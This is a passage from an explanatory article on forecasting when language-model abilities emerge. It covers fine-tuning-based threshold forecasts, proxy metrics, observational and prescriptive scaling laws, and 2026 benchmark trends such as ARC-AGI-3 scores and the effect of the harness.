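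They then left out the more advanced copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, forecasts succeeded when the first model past the threshold had up to 4.3 times the compute of the best model in the fit. The factor was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is based on the earliest successful forecast, although a later one that used more advanced copies narrowly failed.

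Forecasts counted as successes if their error in loss was at most 0.1, a generous margin. Under the scaling law from the first section, lowering the loss from 2.13 to 2.03 takes more than eight times the compute if parameters and data grow together. A forecast could therefore pass the test even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than how far ahead it predicted, although many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1.

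The researchers also forecast a threshold that nobody had reached. Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16 percent of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The researchers fine-tuned them on increasing amounts of data and estimated from the results that the threshold would be at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so the forecast is untested.

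The method needs training examples for the task and small models that can learn the task from those examples. Both may be lacking for long tasks that combine many skills. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability that was already there.

### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow a solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses this to get information from models that score at chance. It gives the model a solution written by a person or a stronger model. At each token, it records the probability the model gave to the solution's next token, how highly the model ranked that token and how uncertain the model was. It averages each of ten such measures in eight ways, for instance by giving more weight to rare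 tokens, to get 80 proxy metrics.

The most relevant test, on choosing training data, used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict how 25 datasets would rank when used to train models with a billion parameters. With about 1/100,000 of the larger models' compute, the best of 80 proxies ordered more than 85 percent of dataset pairs correctly. Ranking the datasets equally well by small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as using the best proxy. A developer who had to choose a proxy in advance might get a worse result.

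In a second test, a combination of proxies ranked 18 finished models on hard maths, science and programming benchmarks. Its rank correlation with the models' actual scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The researchers had chosen the combination using different benchmarks but some of the same models.

The proxies were also used early in a training run to forecast scores later in the run, after 18 times as much compute. The typical error across ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute. The proxies gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks, but were off by 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. These results come from a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, on fairly easy multiple-choice tests.

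For the hard benchmarks, the researchers extrapolated only the proxies, not the scores. To turn a proxy into a score, a forecaster needs models whose scores already vary. If the proxy has climbed from 0.3 to 0.5 while the score has stayed at zero, the forecaster cannot tell from those numbers whether the score will start to rise when the proxy reaches 0.6 or 0.9.

Predicting abilities from a model's internal activity has the same difficulty. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on copies saved early in training also worked on later ones, and cut testing time from about an hour to three minutes. But the probes learn from measured success rates, so they can learn nothing useful while every rate is zero. Berti and colleagues describe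 another approach that uses simpler tasks whose scores correlate with the later ability. With this approach, emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not completely unpredictable.

### Fitting curves across public models

A single model family usually has only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead combined 77 public models from 21 families. Some families get more out of the same compute than others, so the researchers replaced compute with three summary scores, S₁ to S₃, calculated from standard benchmarks. The first is roughly a model's overall ability and accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models. All three together accounted for about 97 percent. Accuracy on a new task is then

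accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where σ is the logistic function and the other constants are fitted for each task.

They applied this to four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and Persian question-answering. With so many models, the jumps became steep but smooth S-curves. They could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where the rise would occur.

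The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them in September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up well. Those for GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting were, in their words, "a bit off", though still better than forecasts based on compute.

The formula alone can't be used to forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, because it requires the model's scores on the standard benchmarks. Someone must first train and test the model, or forecast those scores as well. Ruan and colleagues found that the summary scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute within a family, so forecasting them is possible, but it adds another source of error.

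In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute, after developers have trained them further for particular uses. They fitted S-curves to the scores of thousands of models, then checked whether 98 percent of the models released in the next period scored below the curve. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of 98 percent.

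Even a curve that is far too high has an error of only 2 points on this measure, because every new model falls below it. The researchers therefore also used a second measure, which accounts for how far each score is from the curve. On the second measure, the S-curves' error on later models was 21 percent lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute.

The exception was difficult maths, where new models kept exceeding the old curve. In a separate fit by model size and date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. A forecast from size alone would have missed almost all of that improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested predictions from one period to another only at amounts of compute that both periods covered. Their errors therefore show how well a curve predicts newer models only at scales the older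 data already included.

### Data from one side of a break

Snell and colleagues use a bent line in which every model on the flat side has the same expected score, B, wherever the threshold lies. Scores from those models therefore fit equally well whether the threshold is just beyond the best of them or requires a thousand times as much compute.

A theory can locate a threshold in advance if it connects the threshold's position to something measurable below it, as with the boiling point of water. The density of water changes smoothly between 20 and 90 °C, and measuring it would not reveal that water boils at 100 °C. Vapour pressure also changes smoothly, but physicists know that water boils when this pressure equals that of the surrounding air. At sea level, vapour pressure is 47 percent of air pressure at 80 °C and 69 percent at 90 °C. Extrapolating at the same rate of growth gives a boiling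 point of about 99 °C.

For memorised biographies, the power law relating critical size to a fact's frequency provides such a connection. No comparable theory exists for exams or programming, so the methods described here rely on regularities seen in past models. Those regularities can fail when a network learns a better way to do the task, as in the example with two methods. Even a correct theory might predict only the chance of success, since models of the same size can succeed or fail depending on the random seed.

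### A steady index and a jumping benchmark

Commercial models in 2026 show both a smooth trend and a steep jump. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, for GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI reports for the period since September 2024.

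Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely, changed much faster. The revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6, as the best score when the foundation released the test in March 2026. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

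A steadily rising ability can produce a jump like this. The three scores correspond to odds of about 1 to 199, 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1, so the odds roughly tripled each month in both intervals. An ordinary S-curve with no break would show the same steady growth in odds, but three scores are far too few to establish that the ability follows such a curve. The index can also stay smooth while individual benchmarks jump at different times, as in the quantization model.

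The rise isn't evidence of an algorithmic transition either, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from different companies and differ in training data, training methods and tools. Developers could also have prepared later models for this kind of test once it was public. Any of these differences could raise the score, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. The model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with a second, which used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model.
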